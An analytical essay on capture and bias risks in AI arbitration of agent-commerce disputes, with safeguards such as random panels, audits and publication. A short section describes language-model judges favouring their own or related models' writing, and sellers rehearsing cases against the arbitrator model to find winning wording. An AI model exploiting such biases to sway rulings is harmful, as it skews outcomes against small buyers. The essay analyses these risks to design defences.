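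Egan and colleagues estimated that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. If both sides knew how friendly each arbitrator was to the industry, investors would strike the arbitrators friendliest to the industry, firms would strike those friendliest to investors, and neither kind would have an advantage in selection.

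For 536 of the disputes, the researchers could also see the random lists. Arbitrators who awarded less than average were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who awarded more. Both groups appeared on the same lists for the same cases, so differences between cases can't easily explain the gap. Firms seem to have been better at removing the arbitrators they disliked. When the forum limited the number of strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

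Egan and colleagues then built a model of how arbitrators respond. An arbitrator who wants work has to avoid the firms' strikes, but has little to fear from investors who can't tell arbitrators apart. Every arbitrator therefore has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others are, and the whole pool shifts in the firms' favor. The shift stops because arbitrators also dislike making awards they think are unfair.

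In the calibrated model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 60% of that difference comes from firms choosing better within the pool, and 40% from the shift in the pool itself. Unlike the 50% difference in selection, these dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators would consider fair if they weren't competing for work.

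The study also explains how random lists can fail to protect the weaker side. Randomness keeps the forum from sending firms its favourite arbitrators, but firms can still use what they know about the arbitrators when they strike names. An AI forum that let parties strike models from a random list would have the same problem if only the sellers had tested the models.

### The National Arbitration Forum

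Influence can also come through a forum's owners. The National Arbitration Forum (NAF), which also competed for domain-name cases, was the largest arbitration provider for American debt collection. On 14 July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it, alleging that it presented itself as neutral while hiding extensive ties to the debt-collection industry. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) reports that a settlement took effect ten days later, under which NAF stopped taking consumer and employment cases. It kept its domain-name business.

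According to ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*, the lawsuit alleged that a group of hedge funds tied to Axiant, a large debt-collection agency, owned a stake in NAF through an entity created to hide the connection. MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009) reported that NAF denied the accusations and said it was leaving because of mounting legal costs. The case settled before a court could test either account.

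Congressional staff had meanwhile reviewed NAF's files. The House Domestic Policy Subcommittee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009) reported that creditors brought virtually all of its consumer cases and won almost all of them. It also found that the outcomes of identical cases varied with the arbitrator. A reply from the House Oversight Committee (2012) objected that the review covered only 239 files and that consumers faced the same problems in court.

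The reply's point about win rates is reasonable, because most people who don't repay a loan have no good defence. In one sample of federal lawsuits over unpaid student loans, the government won something in 99.7% of cases, according to the FTC's summary. The differences between NAF's arbitrators are more troubling, because they let NAF affect results by choosing who heard each case. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who had worked as an arbitrator there, said NAF removed her after she ruled against a credit card company in one case, according to the legal blog Disputing. That is one person's account, but pressure of this kind would not show up in any ruling.

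A marketplace for agents could have similar hidden ties. A hotel chain might own part of the arbitration service, or the service might depend on a loan from the chain. Reading the rulings would not reveal either connection.

### When one supplier stands behind both sides

A machine arbitrator may be connected to a party through its model. A buyer's agent, the hotel's agent and the arbitrator could all run on models from one supplier, or the arbitrator could share a supplier with only one side. In the second case, the arbitrator might prefer arguments written by a model like itself.

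Experiments give some reason to worry that language models favour their own writing when they grade it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and that Claude-v1 favoured its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to say whether the differences were a real bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries of news articles and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

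The preference can extend to related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favoured models trained on text from the judge or from another model in its family. A hotel's agent could therefore benefit if its developer had trained it on output from the arbitrator's model, even if the agent used a different model.

These experiments used models that are now outdated, and they tested summaries and chat answers rather than claims over money. Their results may not apply to a dispute in which both sides submit a booking record and a few lines of argument. The preference may be stronger in disputes about meaning, where the writing matters more.

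Even a small preference for parties that use the arbitrator's model would be valuable to a large seller. If using that model raised a hotel chain's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the chain would keep an extra $12,500 over 1,000 disputes of $250. Buyers could cancel the advantage by switching to the same model. Rulings would then favor neither side, but the model's supplier would have gained both groups as customers. A test only for bias between buyers and sellers would not detect the supplier's gain.

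### Rehearsing the case

If a company has access to the model that will arbitrate its case, it could have the model decide the case 200 times before the hearing. With a human arbitrator, it can study past awards but can't test the case this way. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already allows something similar, although its purpose is to help parties assess their cases.

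A hotel chain could write 20 versions of its standard reply to complaints about vague bookings, keeping the facts the same but varying the order, tone and emphasis. If the chance of winning varies evenly between 40% and 60% across all possible versions, a version picked at random wins half the time, while the best of 20 wins about 59% of the time on average. Testing each version 200 times takes 4,000 runs and measures each version's chance of winning only to within about 7 percentage points, so the chain would sometimes miss the best one and gain a little less.

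At one cent a run, the tests would cost $40. The better reply is worth at most about $23 in a single $250 dispute, so a small business with one claim would lose money by rehearsing this thoroughly. A chain with 1,000 similar disputes would gain up to about $22,600. Rehearsal therefore favours repeat players even when everyone can use the model at the same price.

The 40% to 60% range is only an illustration. There is better evidence that presentation matters at all, since Suttle and Lillis changed some models' answers just by reversing the order of the arguments. A forum could make rehearsal less accurate by keeping its prompt and precedent store secret, but that would also make the forum harder for outsiders to check.

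Random assignment does little to stop this. A draw from ten arbitrators prevents the chain from choosing one, but if all ten run on the same model, the chain can prepare for all of them at once. If they run on three models, it can test its reply on each and use the version that does best on average. The draw still protects against an operator steering a case to a particular arbitrator.

Rehearsal also makes selective settlement more effective. In the earlier example, the chain recognised 40 of the 50 strong claims. If rehearsal let it recognise and settle all 50, only the weak claims would reach a ruling, and the chain would win 40 of them. The share of rulings in the store that favour the chain would rise from 70% to 80%, and the chance that the forum settled on the chain's rule from 84% to 94%.

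### Changes that appear in no ruling

The operator of an AI forum controls what the arbitrator sees, so it doesn't need to rehearse. It writes the prompt, decides how the search picks past rulings, and chooses when to replace the model. It can affect every later dispute by changing a line of text, whereas NAF would have had to influence its arbitrators one by one.

Posner and Saran's tests of GPT-4o suggest that an operator could weaken the influence of stored precedents it dislikes by rewording the prompt.

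Operators can also influence rulings by choosing how past rulings are retrieved. Suppose a store holds six rulings for buyers and six for sellers on the same question, and a search returns only three. The operator might rank rulings by date, by similarity or by how often arbitrators have cited them. Even if each criterion sounds neutral, one may put three rulings for sellers at the top. The effect depends on the model, since some models follow recorded outcomes even when those outcomes are wrong, and others hardly respond to them.

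The timing of a model update can shift a lot of money between buyers and sellers. Suppose a forum's current model grants refunds in 45% of disputes and a new one would grant them in 55%. If the forum hears 10,000 disputes a month over $250 purchases, delaying the update by three months leaves sellers with $750,000 that the new model would have returned to buyers. The operator could honestly say it needed more time for testing, and nobody could tell from the rulings that the delay had changed who got the money.

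None of this requires bad intent. An operator might reasonably try to reduce appeals, which take time and suggest that users are unhappy. In Stone's hotel example, the hotel has more to gain from an appeal than the business does, so hotels will appeal more readily. If the operator kept adjusting its prompt until appeals fell, the prompt would tend to end up favouring hotels.

Older defences work poorly against this kind of influence. In the 1990 model, the defence against a corrupt judge depended on traders refusing to pay bribes, but here nobody asks for a bribe. A large holder of UMA's tokens has to cast votes that others can count, but the users of an AI forum may not learn that the operator has changed a search setting.

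The people who pay for the forum may influence these choices without asking for anything. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) observes that companies which arbitrate often typically pay the arbitrators' fees in disputes with consumers and employees, and that both these companies and arbitration providers have strong financial reasons to automate. An operator loses 1,000 cases if a hotel chain leaves, but only one if a small business does. Horton also notes the concern that a system trained on past decisions may repeat their injustices. If those decisions came from a pool of arbitrators that had come to favour firms, the model could learn that bias and keep it after the arbitrators had left.

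### Would machines be harder to capture?

The most promising counter-argument is that a machine arbitrator doesn't need to please anyone to get its next case. Egan and colleagues' model gives this some support, because competition for appointments accounts for 40% of the investors' loss, about $24,000 of the $60,000. A machine arbitrator that earned no fees would not have this reason to favour firms.

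However, the evidence comes from human arbitrators and doesn't cover the operator, which does need customers. The other 60% of the loss comes from firms choosing better among arbitrators who already differ. AI models also differ, so a well-informed seller can pick the one that suits it even if no model is competing for the work.

Another advantage of AI arbitrators is that they can be audited in bulk. An auditor could run a name-swap test on an arbitrator with 10,000 invented disputes. The experiments on sympathy, precedent and wording used similar methods, so there is direct evidence that such tests work on language models. To audit a live forum, the auditor would need the same model, prompt and precedent store that the forum used on the day of each ruling. The auditor would also need to examine disputes that never reached an arbitrator. In the example with 100 disputes, all 60 rulings would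 pass the name-swap test, because the skew came from the 40 disputes that were never ruled on.

The third counter-argument is that small buyers may soon have agents as skilled as those of large sellers. The evidence is mixed. Egan and colleagues found that investors who hired specialist arbitration lawyers got arbitrators who awarded about 8 percentage points more than the arbitrators of investors without a lawyer. Other differences between the two groups might explain part of the gap, but the finding fits the idea that better knowledge reduces the firms' advantage.

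Horton and Chandrasekher found that consumers whose lawyers appeared repeatedly won 32% of their cases, while consumers without a lawyer won 37%. Much of the repeat lawyers' poor record came from one firm that filed standard complaints for people in debt, apparently to harass lenders. The firm was experienced, but its claims were weak. An AI agent that filed a claim over every late delivery might do no better.

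The number of buyers with good agents also matters. In Egan and colleagues' model, the shift in the pool affects even a well-informed investor, because arbitrators respond to what most investors know. Letting the parties strike more names would help informed investors in the model and hurt the others. If only large customers had agents that could compare arbitrators, giving buyers more choice could leave small businesses worse off.

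Skill alone would not stop selective settlement either. When the hotel chain offers a full refund, a good agent should normally tell its principal to accept. Refusing would mean a 20% chance of losing $250, an expected cost of $50, for a precedent that would mostly help other people. But if a favourable rule saved 1,000 later buyers $25 each, they would gain $25,000 in total. A company that ran agents for all of them could pay the first buyer to turn down the refund. It would need that buyer's consent, and it would itself become a repeat player with its own interests.

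Buyers can also act together through mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of separate claims at once. In *Promise and Pitfalls of AI In Mass Arbitration*, Schmitz (2026) argues that AI tools could make this more efficient and accessible. The tactic works partly because the company must pay fees on every claim, which can add up to millions of dollars. Horton sees those fees as one reason companies might want AI arbitrators. If a ruling cost only a few cents, buyers could file more claims, but fees would no longer pressure the company to settle.

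## Safeguards against inconsistency and capture

If cheap rulings remove the pressure that arbitration fees put on large companies, small buyers will depend more on the forum's own safeguards. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, propose layering several imperfect checks on agents' identity and authority, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. A forum could layer its safeguards in the same way, but this helps only if one safeguard can fail without the others failing too. If one operator draws the panels, hires the auditor and runs the appeals, anyone who influences that operator gets past all three safeguards.

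### Random panels

Drawing panels at random makes it harder to capture a forum through its arbitrators. Suppose a hotel chain has influence over 30% of a large pool, and the forum draws five arbitrators independently. The chance that the chain holds exactly k seats is

C(5, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of five. Adding the results for three, four and five seats gives a 16% chance of a majority. If one arbitrator decided alone, the chain would have a 30% chance of getting a friendly one.

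| Share of the pool under influence | At least 3 of 5 seats | At least 4 of 5 seats | At least 2 of 5 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 20% | 6% | 1% | 26% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% | 47% |
| 40% | 32% | 9% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 81% |

Stone's appeal panels need four votes to rule, so the chain could impose a ruling only 3% of the time. But if the original ruling stood whenever a panel fell short of four votes, a chain that won the first round could protect that win with two seats, which it would hold 47% of the time.

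Random panels protect individual rulings from capture better than they protect the rules. A chain that needs one favourable precedent, and can bring ten cases on the same question, has an 83% chance of holding a majority on at least one of the ten panels. A forum could treat a ruling as precedent only after two panels in a row had adopted it. The chain would then have a 19% chance of controlling two consecutive panels among the ten.

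This arithmetic assumes that influence over one arbitrator brings no influence over the others. If the whole pool runs on one model with one prompt, anyone who can sway that model controls all five seats, whichever arbitrators are drawn. If three models each ran a third of the pool, someone who could sway one of them would control a majority in 21% of cases. The forum could reduce that to zero by limiting each model to two seats per case. This limit would do less to prevent honest mistakes, because leading models from different companies make many of the same errors.

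Adding arbitrators to a panel costs little when they are software. Split among five human arbitrators, the $37.50 appeal fee in the Portland case would pay each of them $7.50. The forum also has to stop parties from changing the panel after it is selected. Randomly generated lists of arbitrators did not protect American investors from firms that knew which names to strike, although limiting the number of strikes helped.

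### Publishing rulings

Published reasons let later arbitrators follow a precedent and let outsiders check whether they did. Published outcomes, sorted by party and by operator, can also reveal patterns that no single ruling shows. Because domain-name decisions are public, Geist could show in 2001 that one forum gave a large share of its cases to a few arbitrators. The lawyer Zak Muscovitch found a similar concentration at the same forum in 2010, so publication had not ended the problem.

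California, Maine, Maryland and the District of Columbia require arbitration providers to publish basic facts about how consumer cases end. Horton describes how researchers used these records to learn, among other things, how much cases cost and how long they took. One group found that AT&T, with as many as 165 million customers, faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year. An audit of rulings alone would have missed this, because claims that people never bring don't produce rulings. The disclosure laws probably don't cover a dispute between two businesses, such as the Portland case.

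No general rule of American law requires arbitrators to give reasons, so a forum that wants reasons has to require them in its own rules. It also has to overcome the parties' wish for privacy, one of the main reasons to choose arbitration. A published case file might reveal a firm's prices, its suppliers or where its staff are travelling. But confidentiality also has drawbacks. For example, one lawyer told Bloomberg Government that lawyers don't know how often human arbitrators already use AI, because the proceedings are private.

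For small disputes over standard orders, the case for publication seems stronger. The Portland ruling contains almost nothing the business would need to hide, and its reasoning could help thousands of later buyers. A forum could replace each party's name with a permanent code, so outsiders could still count how often party 417 won. People might guess which code belongs to a very large chain, but a chain that appears in hundreds of cases is also the party whose record most needs checking. In larger disputes, the forum could remove trade secrets from the published version and give an auditor the full file.

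The operator's prompt is harder to publish, because sellers could use it to rehearse their cases. The forum could instead publish a hash of the prompt, model version and search settings with each ruling, and show the originals to an auditor, who could confirm that the operator had not changed them since the ruling.

### An audit for favouritism

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether an arbitrator gives a large hotel chain a 5-point advantage, ruling for it in 55% of cases when an unknown inn would win 50% on the same facts. The auditor invents a set of disputes and writes two versions of each, which differ only in the seller. In one version the seller is a chain with hundreds of past cases in the forum, and in the other it is an inn with none. The auditor submits each version once, in a separate session, and counts a win for the seller if it keeps more than half the money.

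Only the pairs in which the ruling changes are informative. If the seller's identity has no effect, about half of the changes should favour the chain and half the inn. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the imbalance is too large to put down to chance. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)]² / d²

where d is the advantage, here 0.05, and q is the share of pairs in which the ruling changes. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the audit a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point advantage.

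| Pairs in which the ruling changes | Pairs needed | Rulings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 | about 620 |
| 20% | about 630 | about 1,260 |
| 30% | about 940 | about 1,880 |
| 50% | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |

The 20% row is a reasonable starting point, because the large commercial models that Suttle and Lillis tested would have decided up to about a fifth of repeated cases differently. With 630 pairs, the auditor would expect about 126 changes. A 5-point advantage would produce about 79 changes in the chain's favour and 47 in the inn's. A split of 75 to 51 or wider would count as evidence of favouritism. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 3,900 pairs.

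The calculation assumes that the 630 disputes are separate problems, not rewordings of one problem. They should resemble the forum's real caseload, and the auditor has to fix their number before seeing any results. An auditor who tests 20 chains this way should expect about one false alarm even if the forum favours none of them.

At one cent a run, the 1,260 rulings would cost $12.60. If the auditor had to file them as ordinary $250 claims to hide them from the operator, the fees under Stone's schedule would come to $31,500, unless the forum refunded them. Filing planted cases on a schedule throughout the year would catch changes that a single test would miss.

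The experiments on sympathy and precedent suggest that such a test would work, but it would miss selective settlement and rules that favour all sellers equally. Finding those requires the published outcome rates and a count of settlements. An auditor whom the operator selects and pays has the same reason to please the operator that arbitrators have to please the firms that appoint them. Buyers' and sellers' representatives could instead choose the auditor jointly, and a small charge on every claim could pay for the audits.

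The same test can check a model update. Before switching, the forum would run a few hundred past disputes on both the old and new models and count the disputes in which only one of them grants a refund. It should also run the old model twice, to see how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. The forum has to run the test while the supplier still offers the old model.

### Appeals and a shared precedent store

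If several forums sent their appeals to one body, that body could settle questions on which they disagreed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport is the best evidence that a single body can keep rulings fairly uniform, while the two SGS tribunals show that rulings can conflict without one. Ordinary courts can't easily fill this role in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that parties may not add to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award, so two firms can't simply agree that a court will correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes.

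A shared precedent store needs fewer resources, since each forum keeps its own arbitrators and shares only its rulings. But it spreads bad rules as easily as good ones. In the cascade model with arbitrators who are each right 70% of the time, one or two of ten separate forums would, on average, settle on the wrong rule. If all ten followed one store, they would act as a single forum, with a 16% chance that all ten were wrong. The average error is the same, but if the shared rule were wrong, no forum would be applying the better one for comparison.

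An appeal body can improve on this by collecting new, independent opinions. A majority of 25 independent arbitrators would be wrong only about 2% of the time. At $200 each, the panel would cost $5,000, which is far too much for one hotel booking. Spread over 10,000 bookings that raise the same question, the cost is 50 cents per booking.

Centralisation also makes capture more valuable. If a favourable rule is worth $25 to sellers in each dispute, and each of ten forums hears 1,000 such disputes a year, capturing one forum is worth $25,000 a year and capturing the common appeal body is worth $250,000. The appeal body therefore needs stronger protection than any forum below it. It should also review a random sample of rulings, because if it hears only appeals, repeat players will largely determine which cases it hears.

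Whoever runs the shared store could influence rulings by controlling how its search ranks precedents. The American Arbitration Association argues that a standard for recording agents' transactions can't belong to one party or one vendor, because nobody else would trust it. The same reasoning applies to a store of precedents. Each forum could keep a full copy and choose its own search tool, but forums with different tools might then find different precedents and start ruling inconsistently again.

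### What American courts can overturn

The Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to set aside an award if someone obtained it through corruption, fraud or "undue means," if an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt, if an arbitrator's misconduct, such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, harmed a party's rights, or if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. A wrong decision is not one of these four grounds. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough by itself, according to Bloomberg Government. In April 2026, a federal appeals court left an award in place although the arbitrators had failed to make sure the hearing was recorded and had allegedly kept interrupting one side, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn’t Invalidate Arbitrators’ Award* (2026).

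*LaPaglia v. Valve* might have shown how these grounds apply to AI. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video-game company Valve, lost an arbitration and asked a federal court in April 2025 to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he alleged that the award contained facts nobody had put in evidence, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written one passage, and it answered that this was likely.

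That last piece of evidence is weak, and Valve replied that the petition itself attributed a quotation to a case that did not contain it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding who was right, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for this kind of federal case. The dismissal is the latest event listed on Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025).

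For agents, the reason for the dismissal matters more than the allegations. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a challenge (LexisNexis, *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award*, 2026), so a party needs another basis for federal jurisdiction. A dispute over a $250 booking will hardly ever provide one. A state court might hear the challenge, but bringing it would cost far more than the booking.

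Courts can be a stronger check before arbitration starts, when a party asks them not to enforce the clause. Horton describes a Verizon contract that stopped the same lawyers from bringing more than ten related claims at a time. A federal court refused to enforce that limit against 2,712 customers because the last of them would have waited over 150 years. A court could examine a forum's method of choosing arbitrators in the same way, without deciding whether any ruling was correct. The court might give a business less protection than a consumer, and somebody would still have to bring the case.

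### Can a machine be an arbitrator?

The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes "by arbitration." Horton argues from the Act's text, structure and history that in 1925 this meant a decision by a person. If so, federal law doesn't require courts to enforce a contract that sends disputes to a machine, and each state can choose its own policy. Horton prefers leaving the choice to states over a national ban or giving machine rulings the Act's full protection.

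Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, similarly argues that a court cannot confirm an award made only by AI, even if both sides agreed to it. The paper cites legal dictionaries from the time of the Act, which defined an arbitrator as a person, and the Act's provision that arbitrators may summon witnesses to "attend before them." Evans also describes a "vacatur gap." A model with biased training data has no loyalties or bad intentions, so its bias might not count as partiality or misconduct, leaving the losing party with no ground for a challenge.

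The gap may be narrower than Evans suggests. If a hotel chain paid an operator to change the prompt, it would have obtained the award through corruption, whether or not a machine can be corrupt. Unintended bias is a harder case. Schmitz raised an opposing argument with Bloomberg Government, that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and the parties may have agreed to have a machine decide.

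Neither Horton nor Evans objects to a human arbitrator who uses AI as an aid. Evans considers it harder to judge systems like the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, in which a person reviews and signs the machine's draft. A signature would be a poor safeguard if the person approved every draft, so a forum should publish how often its arbitrators change the draft's result.

Escrow makes these legal doubts less important for small deals. If the arbitrators' ruling releases the money automatically, the winner never needs a court to confirm the ruling. The loser would have to sue to get the money back, which it won't do over $250. An escrow-based forum could therefore operate for years without a court deciding whether its rulings are valid.

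### Limits on AI arbitrators

California has legislated on arbitrators' use of generative AI rather than leaving the question to judges. The governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). The enacted text forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

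The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would keep the AI Arbitrator out of cases based in California. The final version still bans delegation, but it is unclear whether an arbitrator who starts from a machine's draft has delegated part of the decision. The section on arbitrators sets no penalty. It is also written in terms of what an arbitrator may delegate, so it is unclear how it applies to a system with no human arbitrator.

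Federal law may limit California's power to enforce the ban. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. If Horton is also right that the Act covers only human arbitrators, California has a stronger legal case for restricting fully automated rulings than for telling human arbitrators which tools to use.

Some European countries avoid the problem by requiring arbitrators to be natural persons. Evans reports that Portugal and the Netherlands require this of every arbitrator, while France requires it in domestic arbitration but not in international cases. Evans also cites a survey of arbitration laws in 11 other jurisdictions, which found none that clearly allowed a robot arbitrator. Requiring a human arbitrator guarantees that a person is responsible for each ruling, but it also rules out the cheapest kind of forum, which may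 be the only kind a buyer with a $250 complaint can afford.

### Who should write the rules?

Bridget McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman argue in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026) that courts and regulators will impose rules on agents' deals if the industry doesn't build its own system first. According to the American Arbitration Association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to apply doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. In two of their examples, reported by Consumer Finance Monitor, a company might be bound under ordinary agency law by a contract its agent negotiated, and one software error repeated in thousands of purchases might lead to a class action.

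McCormack was head of the American Arbitration Association when the paper came out, and the association would gain if agents' disputes went to private arbitration. It sells the AI Arbitrator and is one of the two founding maintainers of the Legal Context Protocol, which lets sellers name an arbitration forum in their terms. It also opposed Senate Bill 574 unless amended, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records. It warned the committee in a letter that well-meant safeguards could impede innovation.

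That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Courts are slow, and few disputes like the Portland case will reach them unless someone combines thousands of claims. But private forums can fragment too, and the companies that gain from their rules may be the ones writing them. Courts publish their reasons, let losers appeal, and don't depend on hotel chains for income. A forum could draw on these strengths by treating any court ruling on agents' orders as binding on its own arbitrators, which would give it a source of precedent that neither its operator nor its largest customers control.
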